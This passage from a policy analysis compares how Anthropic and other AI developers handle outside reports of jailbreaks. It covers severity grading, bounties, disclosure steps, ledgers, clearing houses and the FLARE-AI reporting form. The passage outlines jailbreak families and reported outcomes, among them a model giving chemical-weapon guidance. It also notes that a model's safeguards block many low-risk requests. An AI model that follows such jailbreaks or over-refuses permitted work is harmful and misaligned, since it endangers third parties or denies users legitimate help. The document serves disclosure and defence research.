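A developer that grades jailbreaks of its own models can start immediately. It also knows which other jailbreaks remain unfixed, and a grader needs that information to decide whether to raise the level. Software vendors often score their own flaws too. The developer could therefore give the first grade and let someone else check the serious or disputed ones. CAISI, which has already tested Fable 5's safeguards, could check the grades for cyber jailbreaks. It would mainly need to repeat the comparison with other models, because a biased developer could do the most damage there.

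### A baseline that keeps rising

As other models improve, the same jailbreak output gives an attacker less of an advantage. A jailbreak rated CJS-4 today could become CJS-0 once a freely downloadable model can do the same work, even if that work remains just as dangerous.

Anthropic has a good argument for grading a jailbreak by the advantage it gives over existing tools. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in Claude protects nobody and takes a useful tool away from defenders. This is the right measure for a decision about one model, such as whether to withdraw Fable 5.

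But the Log4Shell example makes the method look safer than it is. A jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell today scores zero for capability gain because scanners already detect the flaw, and defenders can use those scanners too. If several AI models become able to find unknown flaws, attackers will have more tools before defenders have patches. Jailbreaking any one of these models may then score zero because attackers could use the others, even though the models together have increased the danger.

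The same baseline also affects what Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic treats vulnerability finding as high-risk if other widely available models cannot do it, and as low-risk if they can. Each time a competitor releases a stronger model, Anthropic has a reason to block less and to grade jailbreaks as less severe. If every developer did this, none would have to account for the total risk.

A government should therefore not use CJS alone to judge how dangerous AI models are. It would also need a measure of what a jailbroken model can do, whether or not other models can do it too. Developers could report this alongside the CJS level, and they should regrade old jailbreaks when the baseline changes.

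### Adoption and weapons jailbreaks

Anthropic has invited other developers to join Amazon, Microsoft and Google in drafting the scale. Helping to draft it is a smaller commitment than using it to grade jailbreaks of one's own models. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability disclosure programme, so it would also need a better way to receive reports before a common scale could help outside researchers much.

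CJS covers only cyber jailbreaks. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave supported it and urged developers to work together on similar scales for other catastrophic risks. They suggested that a rubric for biology could draw on existing standards such as BioTIER.

0DIN had already extended JEF in that direction. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes new modules for chemical and biological threats, illicit drugs, genetic manipulation and copyright violations. Each module gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content the model produces, and these scores feed into the overall JEF score. They measure how complete an answer is, which is a poor guide to how much it would help someone make a weapon.

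Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks has a similar limitation because its terms base payment on how detailed and accurate the answers are. An answer could earn full marks even if another model gives the same information freely, as DeepSeek's did for the first question of the 2025 demo. Such an answer would probably score zero for capability gain on the CJS scale.

Anthropic could add a capability-gain test to its biological grading, but the test would be harder to run and to publish. Researchers can check whether exploit code works by running it on a computer they control, but they can't safely make a pathogen to check whether a model's answer is correct. Publishing the results could also show which information is hard to find elsewhere. An independent grader could run the test in confidence and publish only the severity level.

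## Comparing Anthropic's record with coordinated disclosure, step by step

Security teams developed coordinated disclosure for software bugs, and some of its rules fit jailbreaks badly. A fair comparison has to allow for the differences between bugs and jailbreaks. It also has to identify which rules each difference actually weakens, because AI companies cite these differences as reasons to refuse reports they could accept.

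### Where a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Correcting a faulty line of code usually stops the attack that exploited it. Fixes to machine-learning models are rarely as clean. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that developers may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. The paper gives the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is almost useless, and even thousands may lead only to an update of the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get emails past the filter. Similarly, a jailbreak report needs to describe a method for getting harmful answers, not just give one example.

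Without a complete patch, the usual rule of publishing full details after the fix is risky because the method may still work some of the time. Private notice, a deadline for a first response and a test of the repair still make sense. Anthropic's exchange classifier, for instance, didn't stop every attack, but the one complete success against it took a tester 100 hours.

Jailbreaks are easier to fix than React's flaw in one respect. React's users had to install a patch themselves, while Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, so a new classifier can protect every customer at once. A vendor of a closed model therefore has less need to wait after a repair before describing the flaw, unless other vendors' models still have it. But customers can't see which version they are using, and nobody outside can reproduce the original problem after a repair. Cattell and colleagues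 list both as obstacles to tracking flaws in hosted models. Outsiders must therefore trust the vendor that the repair works, so an independent check matters more than it does for ordinary software.

When one technique works on many vendors' models, the case for early notice and an outside coordinator is stronger, but the embargo is harder to manage because each developer has its own training and classifiers and will finish its repair at a different time. Coordinators can also overlook a vendor. CERT/CC's 2025 advisory on the Inception jailbreak names Microsoft's Copilot among the affected products but has no entry for Microsoft in its vendor list.

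A repair may also block harmless requests. Software patches can have side effects too, but a security patch normally removes something that no legitimate user wanted. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5's safety margin blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. At some point a vendor may reasonably decide that a minor jailbreak isn't worth fixing. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) reports that GitHub gives this kind of trade-off between security and usability as a reason for accepting some low AI risks. The trade-off weakens the presumption that a vendor should fix every confirmed flaw, but the vendor still has a duty to tell the finder what it decided. If it does make a repair, it should say how many more harmless requests the model now refuses.

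Jailbreaks also lack an agreed identifier. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component, but someone who gets a drug recipe out of Claude hasn't stolen data or disabled anything. CERT/CC gave the Inception advisory its own number, VU#667211, but no CVE identifier. A useful identifier would also have to specify which Claude it applies to. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that developers need to know the model, its version and whether the user reached it through the website, the API or another company's product, while most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. This administrative gap doesn't excuse anyone from any disclosure step, but without a shared identifier, a finder can't easily tell whether a report marked "resolved" covers next year's model.

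Finally, a jailbreak's output may itself be dangerous. That rules out publishing weapons jailbreaks in full, but the vendor can still publish a dated notice with credit to the finder and the status of the fix. Even when reporting privately, a finder could break the law by keeping child sexual abuse material as evidence that a model generated it.

### The five cases

The table rates each case with those allowances in mind. "Partly met" means somebody took the step for only some vendors or findings, or with a serious condition. "Unknown" means it isn't clear from the published record whether anyone took the step. The bounties are the private paid programmes, and the Fable 5 column covers the Amazon finding and the unpaid reporting programme that followed.

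| Step | Many-shot study | Best-of-N | 2025 challenge | Bounties | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to affected vendors | Met | Partly met | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Time allowed | Unknown | Unknown | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| Fix before publication | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Partly met | Met |
| Public detail | Met | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Finder's right to publish | Met | Met | Unknown | Not met | Partly met |
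| Independent coordinator | Not met | Partly met | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Check that the fix holds | Partly met | Unknown | Partly met | Met | Partly met |

**Notice.** The many-shot researchers briefed many developers before publishing, but Anthropic never named those developers, so a stricter assessor might rate this step only "partly met". The best-of-N warning went through the Frontier Model Forum, but Gray Swan, whose model the researchers had also jailbroken, was not a member. Anthropic has not reported whether the jailbreaks from the challenge and the bounties worked on other companies' models. Some probably did, since they used techniques such as ciphers and role-play, which are not specific to Claude. With Fable 5, Anthropic was the vendor that needed notice, and nobody has established whether Amazon told it before the government heard.

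**Time allowed.** The challenge is rated "met" because no customer relied on the classifiers yet, so Anthropic could take as long as it liked to repair them. The biological bounty gives Anthropic plenty of time, but its embargo has no end date. Fable 5 is rated "not met" because the government's directive left the company hours, and the rating doesn't imply that Anthropic was at fault.

**Fix before publication.** Best-of-N is the most debatable case because it was published without a fix. Arguably no complete fix exists, so waiting for one would have meant never publishing, but a partial defence was close. The researchers expected classifiers on prompts and answers to help, and Anthropic announced its Constitutional Classifiers two months later. A delay like the 50 days CERT/CC gave vendors over Inception would have brought out the attack and a possible defence at nearly the same time. Still,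 there were decent reasons to publish early. Other developers had no such classifiers ready, and the attack was simple enough for somebody else to find in the meantime.

Anthropic did best on this step with Fable 5, partly by accident. Customers could not use the model between Anthropic's first statement and the model's return with a new classifier, except for about an hour on the first evening. Anthropic had not planned to withdraw the model, and it would not normally do so for a finding it considered minor.

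**Public detail.** Other researchers could rebuild both published attacks from the papers. For the challenge and the bounties, Anthropic described the kinds of attack that worked but said less about when it fixed them. It never released the Amazon report or the test counts behind its success rate. Anthropic could have given the missing dates and counts safely, since none of these cases required it to print working prompts for weapons questions.

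**Finder's right to publish.** The two "met" marks here are weak evidence because Anthropic staff had worked on both studies. For the challenge, Anthropic asked participants to follow its disclosure policy, but the published *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) is marked as updated on 14 February, four days after the demo closed, so it isn't the version they worked under.

Under the reported terms of the cyber jailbreak programme, a finder may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's software bug bounty uses similar language and "fully" supports the right to publish, but it asks finders not to disclose even the existence of a flaw until Anthropic has given written confirmation. If the jailbreak programme works the same way, a finder who never receives that confirmation can't exercise the right to publish.

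**Independent coordinator.** HackerOne handled submissions for the challenge and the bounties, but it was Anthropic's contractor. CAISI tested the repaired Fable 5, but it belongs to a government that was a party to the dispute. Best-of-N gets half a mark for going through the Frontier Model Forum, because the forum's members are the companies it warns. Inception was the only jailbreak of Claude in this history that went through an independent coordinator, CERT/CC, and Anthropic gave CERT/CC no statement. A shortage of coordinators therefore doesn't fully explain Anthropic's weak record on this step.

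**Checking that the fix holds.** Anthropic did this best in its bounties, where it sent each new classifier design back to outside attackers and published how often they succeeded. The later tests also covered the kinds of attack that won the 2025 challenge, but Anthropic has not reported rerunning the winning prompts. For many-shot jailbreaking, measurements in "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" suggest that a newer Claude resisted the plain attack much better, although they were not designed to test the fix.

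### How Anthropic treats flaws in other people's software

Anthropic holds other vendors to firmer terms than it accepts for jailbreaks of Claude. The table uses the shorter deadlines that it announced in November 2026:

| | Flaws Claude finds in others' software | Jailbreaks outsiders find in Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for disclosure | 30 days if critical or high in severity, otherwise 45, or when a patch is out | None for biological jailbreaks; agreed with Anthropic for cyber ones |
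| If the vendor doesn't answer | After 15 days, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator | No promised response time |
| Extra time | 14 days on request if a fix is under way | As long as Anthropic wants |
| Disputed severity | Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer | Anthropic decides |
| Public record | A running count and a ledger of findings | Occasional papers and posts |

The fourth row counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic lets maintainers grade their own bugs, so it isn't claiming a privilege when it grades its own jailbreaks. The difference in the second row is harder to defend. A maintainer who ignores Anthropic for 15 days can expect to hear from a coordinator, but Anthropic's published terms provide no such step when Anthropic ignores a finder.

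Anthropic does not always enforce its disclosure deadlines. In June 2026 the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had still not disclosed after the old 90-day deadline. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days on serious bugs that had passed that deadline. Some leniency is sensible. According to Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of its reports by 2 November but had patched only about one in eight of the total. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins warning that they would "just burn out" under the shorter deadlines that Google Project Zero is also introducing. Anthropic has a weaker claim to such leniency over jailbreaks of Claude, because it is a large company and sells the product.

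The policy's 30-day deadline would be unsafe for biological jailbreaks, but its ledger would transfer well, and so would its escalation to an outside coordinator, which reveals nothing to the public.

For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the text of the report. The same text always gives the same hash, even a small change gives a different one, and nobody can practically work out the text from the hash. Anthropic can therefore post the hash on the day it records a finding, without revealing the report, and prove later that it hasn't altered the text. It adds the severity and discovery date to the entry once the maintainer has the report, and the project's name and the kind of bug when the disclosure period ends.

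A jailbreak ledger could work the same way without ever revealing the prompt. Anthropic would post the hash, the date and the severity, and later whether it had fixed the jailbreak. If Inception had such an entry, the finder could give his original report to an independent tester, who could check that it matched the hash and then run the prompts. Anthropic would have to add random text before calculating the hash, because otherwise an attacker could guess versions of a short or partly public prompt until one produced the right hash.

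Anthropic has relaxed a secrecy rule before. Partners in Project Glasswing originally had to keep what they found with Mythos inside the programme. In May 2026 Anthropic began telling them they could share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters. Software flaws are safer to share than weapons instructions, but the change shows Anthropic can replace a general ban with conditions.

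### What other developers accept

Anthropic's record compares better with its competitors' records than with its own policy. Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Eleven companies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted them as eligible vulnerabilities. The study covers policies up to August 2025, so it misses programmes that opened later, including the one for Fable 5.

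The companies give several reasons for refusing. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and partly because fully preventing them may be impossible. The first reason makes sense if the worry is one customer reading another's data, but not if a user wants help attacking somebody else. The second is a reason not to promise a complete fix, but Anthropic has shown that a developer can still make useful partial ones. Meta excluded some AI flaws because nobody could reproduce them consistently. "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" deals with that problem by reporting success rates instead of single prompts.

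Of the four competitors, OpenAI comes closest to Anthropic. It pays for biological jailbreaks through a private programme, under a non-disclosure agreement that covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. It also has one public form for harmful content and another, through the bounty company Bugcrowd, for security flaws. Longpre and colleagues found that the content form offered no way to publish reports or share them with other organisations. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a separate policy for flaws it finds in other people's products, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025). Both companies therefore accept coordinated disclosure as the norm for flaws in other people's software.

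Google DeepMind relies on reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal form with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither option lets the user describe the jailbreak method. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic fixed the Amazon technique in 18 days, which supports their view for narrow jailbreaks but not for universal ones.

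Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes them from its bounty and directs people who find them to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but his report was the kind the address is meant for.

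Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety. In its summer 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The grades cover more than jailbreak reporting, which may be why Google DeepMind ties with two companies whose reporting channels are clearly better. Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic's software bug form, unlike OpenAI's and Google's, accepts anonymous reports.

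### A system for outside researchers

In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed a general system for people outside an AI company to report flaws. It had three main parts: standard reports with rules for testing, legal protection for researchers who follow them, and a centre that passes reports to everyone affected. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends much the same and explains how the centre could sort its reports. Each report would carry tags, and organisations would subscribe to the tags they cared about. For example, Meta might subscribe to the tag for its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to the tag for cybersecurity.

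Legal protection, or safe harbour, would help most jailbreak finders, because testing a model's safeguards can violate the developer's usage policy. It is also the part of coordinated disclosure most open to objection. A researcher can show that a web server is vulnerable without reading the customer data stored on it, but one who jailbreaks a model with a question about weapons has the weapons information as soon as the test succeeds. A broad safe harbour would therefore also protect someone who was collecting such information and called it research.

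The testing rules could reduce this risk by limiting people to approved questions, as Anthropic's biological bounty does. But those questions are sensitive too, so someone would have to vet the people who receive them. The objection is weak for most jailbreaks, because a researcher who gets Claude to insult people or explain a well-known hacking technique has gained nothing dangerous. A developer could protect that work without vetting anyone.

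### Letting a panel decide what counts as a flaw

Cattell and colleagues focused on a different problem. Vendors and finders often disagree about whether a model has a flaw at all. Under their system, each vendor would publish a detailed model card, a document describing the model's purpose and known limits. A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that stated intent and scope. The finder would submit example prompts and answers, and the vendor would check them against the card. If the vendor rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel.

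The panel could also review confidential evidence. If a finder submitted 50 harmful answers and the vendor replied that they came from a million attempts, the vendor could show the panel its own test results in private, and the panel could decide whether the sample was misleading. This kind of review would have suited the dispute between Anthropic and Pliny the Liberator over whether his results with Fable 5 were harmful.

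Cattell and colleagues also wanted the system to keep the examples from every accepted report and retest them from time to time, which would help settle disputes like the one over Inception.

The proposal's weakness is that the vendor writes the card and can exclude known problems that it doesn't intend to fix, or can't fix, within a year. One sample exclusion, for a language model with no protections, puts attacks through the prompt out of scope. Anthropic already states that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so it could list jailbreaks as a known limit, and the panel would then have nothing to judge.

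Cattell and colleagues propose widening a card's scope when many people start using a model for something its maker hadn't planned. That helps with unexpected uses but not with a weakness the vendor has openly excluded. The panel would need a minimum scope that no vendor could opt out of, at least for severe harms such as weapons and cyberattacks.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Besides grading jailbreaks, the independent clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would accept reports all year and check who the finders were. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. It would then help the finder publish, pay a bounty from money the developers contributed, and release figures on how long repairs took. The clearing house would fill the coordinator row of the table, and its repair times would provide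 information Anthropic has mostly left out.

But the clearing house would also hold working jailbreaks for every major model, which would make it an attractive target for theft. CERT/CC has faced a similar risk since 1988 because it handles unfixed software flaws, but a stolen software flaw loses much of its value once people install the patch, while a stolen jailbreak may be adaptable to the next model. The clearing house could limit the damage by deleting prompts after developers had received them and keeping only hashes, severity levels and dates. It would then have to ask developers for the prompts each time it wanted to retest a fix.

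Developers may also hesitate to join a clearing house. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could help people sue a company for negligence. A dated notice from a clearing house would be such a record. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this fear already leads some companies to leave reports unanswered, although they have no direct evidence. If they are right, the companies that most need a clearing house would be the hardest to recruit to a voluntary one.

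### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is the only one of these proposals that people can already try. Its developers surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including two from Anthropic. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models probably have the same flaw. A finder who wants to warn everyone must fill in a separate form for each company, which can take a day or more.

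FLARE-AI replaces these with one form. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Otherwise it asks for six to 30 pieces of information, depending on the earlier answers. The finder can download the report without sending it anywhere, or choose recipients from the developers, coordinators and databases that the software suggests. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default.

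One of the destinations is VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling reports. Staff review each report and, when warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, they can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes, which would begin to close the identifier gap. However, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledged in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that when the tool launched on 1 July 2026, it was still a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

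The main doubt is whether delivery is the main obstacle, since a company can ignore a well-organised report as easily as a messy one. A better form would not have made the six silent companies in the Inception case answer CERT/CC. It might have caught the apparent omission of Microsoft, and it would save finders a lot of work. FLARE-AI's developers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

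The form also needs a stronger safeguard for weapons jailbreaks. The recipients it automatically suggests can include incident databases, some of which exist to publish reports. The check at the start covers only child sexual abuse material, so a careless finder could send a working biological jailbreak to far more people than need it. A fourth question could fix this by restricting such reports to the affected developers and a coordinator with secure handling.
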